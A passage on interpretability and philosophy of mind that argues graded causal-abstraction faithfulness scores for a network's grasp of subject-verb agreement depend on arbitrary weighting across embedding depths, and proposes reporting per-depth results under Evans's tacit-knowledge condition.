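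The remaining reply is that a network can satisfy the criterion to a degree. Geiger and colleagues measure how faithful an algorithm is on a scale, and they hold that the right measure depends on the situation. But with infinitely many sentences, the choice of measure can determine the result. Suppose a network passes every swap up to level 6 and fails every swap beyond it. If each level gets half the weight of the one before, starting with one half for level 1, the network scores 98%. If levels 1 to 100 get equal weight, it scores 6%. No distribution can weight infinitely many levels equally, so there is no neutral score.

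The degree to which a network meets Evans's condition depends on how far the common cause reaches. Reporting how well a fixed direction works at each depth is better than combining the results into one number. On this approach, the network has tacit knowledge of agreement over the depths at which the direction works. Whether the rule extends further depends on whether the same state still determines the verb when the network has more layers or steps.
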